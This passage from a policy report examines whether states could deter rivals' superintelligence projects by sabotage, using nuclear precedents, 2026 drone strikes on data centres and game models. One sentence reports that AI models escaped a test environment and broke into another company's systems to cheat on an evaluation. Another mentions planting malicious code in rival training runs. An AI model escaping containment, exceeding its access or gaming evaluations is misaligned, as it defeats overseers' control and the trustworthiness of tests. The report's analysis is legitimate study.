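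These examples show that vague threats can work. But a pilot can easily stay well away from NATO airspace, while an AI company moves closer to the limit whenever it improves its products. Under a strict limit, ordinary business would count as a threat, while a loose one might permit everything except the final step.

MIRI would put the limit much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or on how much computing power a developer may gather in one place. Rivals could monitor such a limit more easily, but countries would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better inspections could support earlier limits with wider safety margins, so the disagreement is partly about how much useful AI development to give up.

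### Too little time to respond

A rival might cross the limit and finish its project before anyone could stop it. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there would be plenty of time for sabotage, because most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence.

Several months may still be too short for an orderly escalation. Suppose a government needs two months to confirm that a recursion has begun and decide what to do, then allows one month for covert sabotage and another for an open cyberattack before it considers missiles. If the recursion takes a year, the government still has eight months left when it considers missiles. If the recursion takes three months, it finishes before the government has tried an open cyberattack. A government that expected the shorter timetable would have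 reason to skip the milder steps.

According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND critics also argue that a state that built superintelligence first could use it to block sabotage. A state that thought it could win quickly might therefore respond to the threat of sabotage by speeding up.

AI Frontiers also warns that each side may expect an attack on its own project and decide to attack first. This resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear, but the pressure to attack first should be weaker. Destroying a rival's data centre does not destroy its hackers or missiles, so attacking first does little to protect a state's own project. The pressure would grow if the data centre also ran the AI systems that the rival would use for sabotage.

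MAIM works best when AI advances at an intermediate speed. As Delaney points out, China might not notice a very fast American breakthrough in time, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is reasonable if a recursion takes a year or more. If it takes weeks, sabotage can help only if states agree on an earlier limit, and nobody can be sure how long a recursion will take until one has happened.

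### Stopping a project or delaying it

Sabotage may do too little damage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved copy. A cyberattack that destroyed chips would be hard to spread through data centres with different equipment and owners, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

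Missiles would do more damage, but a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

That number may make an attack look harder than it would be today. Delaney notes that computing power is still highly concentrated, so an attacker might need to destroy only the few sites large enough for the most advanced work. But an attack will become harder if developers learn to train across many smaller sites or need less computation. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that, at current rates of improvement, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost about $4 million in five years, which would make it much easier to hide.

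Rehman and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that sabotage might not deter a determined state even if it worked. A state that gives up its project is about as badly off as one whose project is wrecked by a rival, since it loses the project either way.

The earlier figures show how much depends on this claim. In those figures, a sabotaged project was worse than an abandoned one, so a government certain it could control superintelligence had reason to hold back if it saw more than a 67% chance of sabotage succeeding. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the government should try to build superintelligence however likely sabotage is to succeed, unless it sees more than about a 9% chance of losing control of the finished system.

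Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. Such a government would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research. Rivals could also concentrate their threats on the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to encourage it to use safer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would continue at all costs if it expected its rivals to keep escalating.

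The claim that sabotage can delay superintelligence is more modest than the claim that it can prevent it, but it leaves open what the delay would achieve. Suppose the United States leads China by three months and Chinese sabotage delays the American project by six. China is now three months ahead, so the United States has the same reason to attack that China had. The delay makes both countries safer only if China also slows its own work. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the two countries repeatedly sabotaged each other while both continued to make progress.

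An attacker might do more lasting harm by making a rival distrust its own systems. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to use the resulting models. Restoring a saved copy would not reassure them if they did not know when the tampering had begun.

A trailing state could also steal the leader's model. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford, called theft a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft would reduce the trailing state's fear of domination but might speed up the race and give more people a dangerous system.

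If sabotage only causes delay, states might have to threaten something worse. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the aggressor even if the action succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while attacking the country's other industries or armed forces is punishment. MIRI thinks denial would be too weak to outweigh the possible gains from superintelligence and that punishment would be much more likely to start a war.

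MAIM's supporters have not been entirely consistent about the role of retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in their TIME essay that the United States must make clear that destabilizing projects "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The later version is less warlike, but it relies more on sabotage working.

### Could sabotage start the war?

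An attack on a nuclear power's data centres might cause the war it was meant to prevent. As Wildeford notes, the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI data centres also support ordinary businesses and armed forces, so an attack on one could look like the start of a wider campaign.

Using missiles would add a more immediate danger. Delaney writes that China apparently cannot use its long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles for a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American officers who saw one approaching a data centre would have to decide before it landed whether it was the start of a nuclear war.

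Covert sabotage avoids that problem, but the victim may blame the wrong country. The threat of an anonymous attack can still deter, but after an attack, the victim will want to know who was responsible.

AI makes it harder to establish who carried out a cyberattack, because it could imitate another country's programming style or act without a human operator. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation (Gunitsky 2026, in *We’re all going to die?*). During a tense period, the victim of a similar accident might think that a foreign government had attacked it.

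The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with growing suspicion. In his later essay, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it requires states to be permanently ready to strike first at each other's AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would attack threatening projects anyway, and that agreed rules would make the attacks more limited and predictable.

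Whether MAIM would reduce the risk of war depends on how many attacks would happen without it. Suppose there would otherwise be a 20% chance of an attack, and half of all attacks would lead to war, so the risk of war would be 10%. Suppose also that agreed rules would cut the chance of an attack leading to war to 20%. If the rules made sabotage seem more acceptable and doubled the chance of an attack to 40%, the risk of war would fall to 8%. If they tripled the chance of an attack to 60%, the risk of war would rise to 12%.

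Governments that already intend to sabotage each other's AI projects should therefore agree on limits. The case for persuading governments to threaten sabotage is much weaker if they have no such plans, and Mazarr sees no sign that either Washington or Beijing is now thinking in these terms.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The danger of war could also lead a government to abandon its threat. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. Wildeford adds that most people regard training an AI model as a normal activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage. A government would have to be very confident about a future danger to carry out such a bombing despite that view.

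American leaders might also think China was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with few consequences. Even if they believed the threat, they might refuse to negotiate because doing so would look weak. They could avoid some of the embarrassment by presenting a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underestimate national security agencies. These agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect opinion to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, since mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930.

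This reply is convincing for espionage and cyberattacks, which states already carry out. It is less convincing for missile strikes, which would break with decades in which nuclear powers avoided major direct conflict. States would therefore most readily take the actions that critics think are least likely to stop a project. A state could show its determination by starting with small attacks, as MIRI acknowledges, but this would give its rival time to repair the damage and improve its defences.

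Delaney has tried to quantify the whole argument, treating the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI development, delaying it by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

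The result depends heavily on the estimates. The reader who calculated the falling cost of training preferred 90%, 95% and 70%, which give about 60%, but had milder forms of sabotage in mind. Another reader thought 70% was much too high for the first step, because Chinese technology leaders could always assure the government that they were only slightly behind. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that three steps can each be fairly likely even though all three together are unlikely. A strategy that fails three times in four would be a poor defence on its own, but it might still be useful alongside others.

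### When only missiles are left

Developers may respond to the threat of sabotage by improving their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that rivals might then be able to stop a project only with missiles. They object to badly designed deterrence, but think "carefully crafted" measures could still be preferable to racing.

Better protection would not necessarily make an attack more likely. To be worthwhile, an open attack needs a higher chance of success than deniable sabotage does. If security improvements ruled out sabotage, a trailing state would attack in fewer situations, but each attack would be more likely to start a war. Which effect is larger depends on how frightened the state is. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

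Proponents mainly reply that the cost of thorough protection would put a developer behind in the race. They add that if a country went ahead anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have strong evidence of hostile intentions and could consider harsher measures.

A company may have innocent reasons to improve its security. It has to protect its models from criminals and terrorists, as MAIM's own nonproliferation policy requires, and many of the same defences would also hinder foreign spies. A rival therefore could not safely treat every new defence as proof of a bid for dominance.

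Supporters of MAIM would therefore have to ask companies to stop short of the best available protection. To make MAIM more stable, Delaney recommends, among other policies, that its supporters not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", the standard meant to keep out the most capable states. An American government that followed this advice would leave its most valuable technology open to Chinese theft. That choice would be difficult to defend to voters, and it would be dangerous unless China left its own projects equally exposed.

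AI may also make the choice harder to sustain. Systems that write and test software could remove many of the flaws that foreign hackers now use, and replace some of the employees whom foreign agencies might recruit. Security could improve as a by-product of ordinary development. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is strongest while protection is expensive, so governments that wanted to replace covert access with inspections would need to do so before protection became cheap.

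### Responses from Washington and Beijing

Neither government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM by early December 2026. In the United States, the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's organization, has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". The former national security official who called for military drills in September 2026 was also outside the government. Some RAND analysts, including Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, have proposed making AI infrastructure more resilient.

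No Chinese official seems to have replied publicly to the proposal. China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to Gunitsky, and the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from test environments. These statements show concern about American AI, but neither is a threat to sabotage it.

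Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

If Chinese leaders share these views, they have little reason to attack American data centres now, but they might also be slow to recognize a real bid for dominance. A sudden American breakthrough could change their minds quickly, and the two governments might then have to work out during the crisis what each would tolerate.

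## Attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. The closest precedents involve nuclear weapons. The United States let its atomic monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union. Since then, governments have decided whether to attack nuclear programmes in China, Iraq, Syria and Iran. In most of these cases, the target did not yet have a bomb, so attacking it was much less dangerous than attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be today.

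### The attack on China that Washington rejected

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that a Chinese atomic bomb would upset world politics. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) reconstructs his government's response from declassified papers. American military planners studied sabotage, a naval blockade and air strikes. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

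Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case against an attack. He argued that American nuclear superiority was so great that a few Chinese bombs would change little, and that Chinese leaders would be cautious with weapons whose use could bring their own destruction. An attack would probably only delay the programme, and the planners could not be sure of finding every plant. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October.

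American intelligence agencies had misjudged both the date and the design. In late August they thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium plant could have left the real source of the bomb's fuel intact.

The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that governments are reluctant to launch preventive attacks, but Robert Johnson's advice against attacking depended on his belief that a Chinese bomb would not be decisive. An official who expected a rival's AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage could not use the same argument.

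In 1969, during fighting on its border with China, the Soviet Union considered whether to attack China's nuclear sites. China already had a small nuclear arsenal by then. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. American officials said publicly that an escalation of that kind would deeply concern them, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

### Osirak and Iraq's second programme

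Israel feared an Iraqi nuclear bomb, so on 7 June 1981 eight of its F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq was due to start up soon. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it.

The raid had few immediate consequences for Israel. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not strike back. The UN Security Council condemned Israel unanimously, and the United States briefly held up a delivery of fighter aircraft.

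The main dispute is over the raid's longer-term result. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but had neither firmly decided to build one nor set up an organization suited to the task. French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium from the reactor secretly. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a covert weapons programme based on uranium enrichment, which inspectors were not watching. By one widely cited estimate, the programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000.

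Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that without the attack it might have had both a working reactor and an enrichment programme. Nobody can rule this out, but Iraq's effort to build a bomb ended because of the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed, not because of the raid.

An attack can destroy equipment and still bring the weapon closer. Suppose a programme is ten years from success, and an attack destroys three years of work. At the same pace, the government now needs 13 years. If the attack persuades it to work twice as fast, it needs only six and a half. With any increase in speed above 30%, it would get the weapon sooner than it would have without the attack.

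The second programme was also harder to find. At the start of the Gulf War, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, an official American study published in 1993. By then, American aircraft had bombed Iraq for weeks and had been able to fly almost anywhere over the country.

The best example of a preventive attack that worked is in Syria, where Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor under construction in September 2007. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to respond. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, and could not easily have done so because the project depended on one site and on North Korean help. An AI developer with many engineers, saved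 copies of its models and other data centres could recover more easily, as Iraq could after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

### Stuxnet

The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The United States and Israel reportedly built it but have never officially admitted this. They wanted to slow Iran's programme without a war, and American officials also hoped to persuade Israel not to bomb it.

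The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so the attackers probably got the worm inside on portable drives. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. It also replayed normal readings to the operators, who could not tell why the machines were failing.

Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, but it replaced them within months. The journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials estimated that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, and that other experts were more sceptical. One sceptic, Ivanka Barzashka, pointed out in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period when Stuxnet was supposed to have done its damage. Both views could be right if Iran would have expanded even faster without the attack, but no one can observe whether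 it would have.

Iran's retaliation was limited and also took the form of cyberattacks. American officials blamed Iran for attacks that disrupted the websites of large American banks in 2012 and 2013, and suspected it of the August 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the state oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet therefore supports the claim that states can sabotage each other covertly without starting a war, which the lower steps of the MAIM escalation ladder rely on. It is much weaker evidence that covert sabotage alone can stop a determined government.

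AI companies are easier to enter than an isolated enrichment plant, but a developer can restore a saved copy of a damaged model much faster than Iran could replace its centrifuges.

### Bombing Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began a much larger attack on Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. Israel called the attack preemptive, but it was closer to preventive. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of highly enriched uranium would have let it move towards one quickly.

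Nine days later the United States joined in. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest American conventional bombs on enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. A submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan.

Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel during the 12-day war and killed about 30 people. It responded to the United States with more restraint, giving warning before it fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Nobody was hurt there, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

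Officials disagreed about how long the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon later spoke of up to two years, while Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. After the bombing, his inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which made the rest of the programme even harder to monitor.

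The peace lasted about eight months. At the end of February 2026, American and Israeli forces launched a major assault on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior officials, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. This time Iran retaliated well beyond American bases, striking airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities in neighbouring countries and closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

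The difference between the two wars matters for any plan that counts on a restrained response. In 2025 Iran's leaders could treat the American bombing as a limited attack that they would survive. In 2026 the attackers killed the head of state, and the government had much less to lose by escalating. A country that considered its AI programme essential to its survival might respond to a strike on its data centres more as Iran did in 2026.

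### Which programmes governments attack

The best-known cases may give a distorted picture, because historians remember raids better than decisions not to attack. Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who later argued for reaching AGI quickly, and Matthew Fuhrmann tried to correct for this in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They compared pairs of countries year by year, including the many pairs in which neither country considered an attack.

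They found that governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. They attributed this to how threatened a government would feel if that particular country acquired nuclear weapons.

Iran in 2025 fits the pattern. So does China in 1963, since Chinese and American troops had fought in Korea a decade earlier. All three conditions would also apply if Washington were considering an attack on a Chinese AI project, but the condition about autocracy would not apply if Beijing were considering an attack on an American one.

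But the study counts both attacks that governments considered and attacks they made, so it explains when governments consider an attack better than it predicts whether they will make one. Many of the attacks carried out also took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the bombing of reactors during the Iran–Iraq War. A government already at war risks less by adding one more target. The finding about autocracy may also not apply well to AI, since Chinese leaders could fear American superintelligence even if its owners were democratic.

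### Drones against Amazon's data centres

Iran's retaliation in 2026 included what analysts believe were the first deliberate air strikes on commercial data centres. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike.

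AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, customers can keep running in another. The drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates, which removed much of that protection at once. In Bahrain, one zone had a long power cut and continuing connection problems. The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services, and customers across the region had trouble with banking, payments and delivery apps.

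Amazon reported that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that its fire-suppression systems caused water damage inside the buildings. Firefighters also shut off the electricity and the backup generators. On Tuesday, two days after the strikes, Amazon was still working to restore the sites and was advising customers to move their work to other regions. It said full recovery would depend on repairing the damaged infrastructure.

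Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that American forces ran some of their computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude model, which they used for some intelligence tasks. It was unclear whether the strikes affected this work. Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American technology companies.

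RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether the sites were being used for military work. Iran could have had other reasons to hit them. The Gulf states had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and strikes would make the region look riskier to investors. The disruption also made ordinary people and businesses feel the effects of the war, and put pressure on American companies that matter to the US stock market.

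### How far the Gulf strikes apply to AI projects

The strikes confirmed part of the argument behind MAIM. Data centres are large and easy to find, and an attacker can disable one without hitting the computers. Sam Winter-Levy, who doubts that AI will make a disarming nuclear strike possible, told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a site fully offline. Generators and gas turbines are also exposed. The fences and cameras that most data centres use to keep out intruders offer no protection against drones.

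Attacking data centres is also cheap. Analysts usually put the price of a Shahed drone at tens of thousands of dollars, while a large AI data centre costs billions. If each drone cost $50,000 and air defences shot down 90% of them, a salvo of 20 would cost $1 million and have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. One drone might not disable a large site, but the attacker could afford many more. Chris McGuire, a former technology official in the Biden White House, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences.

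Iran was already at war and wanted to harm the United States and its partners, not to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI. Disrupting a bank's website for a few days was enough for that purpose, but an attack meant to stop an AI project would have to delay it long enough to change who wins the AI race. A developer might recover as customers did, by moving its work elsewhere, although moving a very large training run would be harder because few sites have enough of the right chips.

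The attacks also took place in small American partner countries, within a few hundred kilometres of Iran. A Shahed drone launched from Iran could not reach Virginia. China could attack the United States with long-range missiles, which might be mistaken for nuclear ones, or with drones smuggled into the country, but either would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

Some of the most advanced computing may be built outside the superpowers' territory. The companies behind Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, intend it to be the largest AI facility outside the United States. A rival could attack such a site without killing people in the United States, which might make the risk look acceptable. American leaders would then have to decide how far to go in defending a company's computers in another country. For China, the Abu Dhabi campus would be a less dangerous target than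 a data centre in Texas, but destroying it would also do less to stop an American project.

The law of war gives data centres only partial protection. Armed forces may attack a building that serves both civilian and military users, but only if the expected military benefit justifies the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that outsiders usually cannot tell which customers a cloud data centre serves, and work can move between sites. A government that wanted to bomb an AI project would have the same difficulty, and could seriously harm civilians if hospitals or payment systems used the same computers.

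### When AGI might lead to preventive attack

The nuclear cases and the Gulf strikes suggest that governments can attack but often have good reasons not to. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND tried to work out which considerations would prevail in a race to AGI. They revised their 2025 working paper under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, sets out their four variables:

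- the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect, including how large, fast and lasting it will be;
- how well the available kinds of preventive attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

A state is most likely to attack when it expects to become weak enough for a hostile rival to prey on it, and believes it can prevent this by force without suffering unacceptable harm. With AGI, the danger is greatest if leaders expect that whoever builds it first will quickly gain explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and keep them. A large advantage that rivals could copy within a year would give them less reason to fight.

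For the United States and China in late 2026, these variables point in different directions.

| Variable | Reasons for China or the United States to attack | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AI is improving quickly and could automate its own development | The public lead is a matter of months, and most Chinese experts reportedly expect gradual competition |
| Effectiveness of an attack | The largest training runs need a small number of very large sites | Researchers, saved models and knowledge of the methods would survive |
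| Cost of an attack | Covert sabotage may avoid open war | Either side could retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| Inevitability of conflict | Both governments prepare for a possible war over Taiwan | Both are still trading and have begun formal talks on AI |

The most dangerous change would be in the top row, because leaders could change their minds about AGI much faster than either country could move its data centres or rebuild its forces. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants responded to an imagined AGI breakthrough. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left.

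Warning governments about AI could help them prepare inspections and crisis channels, but it might also make them more tempted to attack. Import AI asks whether it is better to explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become, or to say little and hope that the technology itself brings stability. Keeping leaders uninformed would be a poor solution, because a sudden breakthrough could alarm them when it was too late to prepare.

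Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of preventive war was low in absolute terms. They thought a country with a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack a rival that was catching up than a country without AGI was to start a war to prevent a monopoly.

That ranking may seem surprising given the earlier worked example, in which a trailing state that feared the leader's victory needed only a 44% chance of success to justify an open attack, while a leader seeking lasting control needed about 91%. But if AGI made failure much less damaging for the leader, say −20 instead of −100, the leader would need only a 67% chance. AGI might also raise the leader's actual chance of success by improving its cyberattacks and intelligence. The trailing state, by contrast, would have to attack a stronger country based on a forecast about a system that did not yet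 exist.

Nuclear history only weakly supports this ranking. The United States did not fight to preserve its atomic monopoly, though that monopoly never gave it a decisive advantage. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran to remain the only nuclear power in its region. In each case it was stronger than its target and did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. A country with an AGI monopoly might feel similarly safe attacking a rival without nuclear weapons, but probably not attacking China, Russia or the United States.

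### Stokes's proposal to prepare for strikes on China

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes argued that the US government should start working out what it would do if China were about to reach AGI first. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama White House and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) divides the contest into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do.

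Stokes was mainly concerned about a surprise Chinese breakthrough. He recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China, with options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes. He said that in an extreme case the government should consider bombing the data centres that trained or ran the Chinese system, possibly before it reached AGI. Defence and intelligence agencies would have to decide what evidence would justify such an attack, which buildings to hit and with what weapons.

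Wilkins reports that Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Bombing, however, would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed in their modern rivalry, and could lead to general war. He also wanted the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI, and to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

Stokes published a recommendation that the United States plan and rehearse strikes on Chinese data centres, but he did not call for an attack under present conditions. Many news reports made the proposal sound more definite. The headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German technology site WinFuture, calls it a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb Chinese data centres. Preparing for a strike can still affect a rival, since Chinese planners cannot know how a future American president would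 use the results.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, called strikes based on how China might use its data centres in the future "the height of recklessness". He warned that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. WinFuture reported that Chinese state media compared armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

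Stokes's own analysis gives Washington a reason to wait. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would have to turn it into economic or military power at a reasonable cost. He also thinks AGI is not yet the central goal of China's AI community, and might never be. If turning AGI into power took years, the United States could use that time to build its own system or steal one, and would have little reason to risk war. The case for a strike would be much stronger if AI could rapidly improve itself or quickly produce decisive weapons.

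Even then, the government would need to know that the moment had come. Stokes recommends tracking the chips and other inputs that AGI requires, and the performance of the most advanced models. He admits that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrived gradually or outsiders could not observe it. In 1964 American intelligence misjudged the date of China's first nuclear test even though it had photographed the test site. The signs of AGI would be less distinctive than a test tower in the desert, and openly discussing bombing would give China more reason to hide them.

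## Game models and simulations of the race

Game models supplement history, which can only suggest how a government might decide whether to attack a rival's AI project. Researchers list the players' choices, put a value on each outcome, and work out what players who cared only about those values would do. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so they apply to the real race only to the extent that the assumptions fit it.

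Three recent models reach different conclusions about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would hold rivals back. They differ mostly on what a state can expect if it waits.

### A game in which both sides choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) models the race as a contest between the United States and China. In the first version, which they play only once, both sides choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

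Suppose, for illustration, that two states each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is then a dominant strategy, meaning that each state does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival sabotages.

Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will make both sides hold back, so that neither has to carry it out. In Root's first game, both sides commit sabotage and end up worse off. The game is played only once, so neither side can reward the other for restraint.

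Repetition often encourages cooperation in such games, because a state that cheats in one round can lose its rival's cooperation in later ones. With the payoffs above, a threat of permanent sabotage after any cheating can sustain cooperation if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. Root, however, finds that repetition, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" (destabilizing weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce) all increase the incentive to compete.

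A wonder weapon can undo the benefits of repetition by ending the game. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round. Lasting cooperation is then worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth only 13 because mutual sabotage follows. But cheating might also produce a weapon that ends the contest and is worth 50 to its owner. If the chance of this is above 41%, cheating is the better choice, since the victim cannot punish a rival that has already won. A successful disarming strike would have the same effect.

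In the last version of the game, Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These shared risks could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile for both countries.

Suppose any sabotage in the invented game lowers both sides' payoffs by a further 2, because it makes everyone's projects more hurried and secretive. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But a state that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, so cooperation becomes possible but is not guaranteed.

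The first result holds only if a country gains more from sabotage than it loses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether either country could eliminate the other's AI programme, and points out that both have nuclear weapons. If sabotaging a cooperative rival carried a 5% chance of a war with a payoff of −100, the expected payoff from sabotage would fall from 4 to about −1, and sabotage would no longer be the dominant strategy.

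### When slower research makes cooperation stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose only how fast to develop AGI, with no option to sabotage each other. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks.

In this model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

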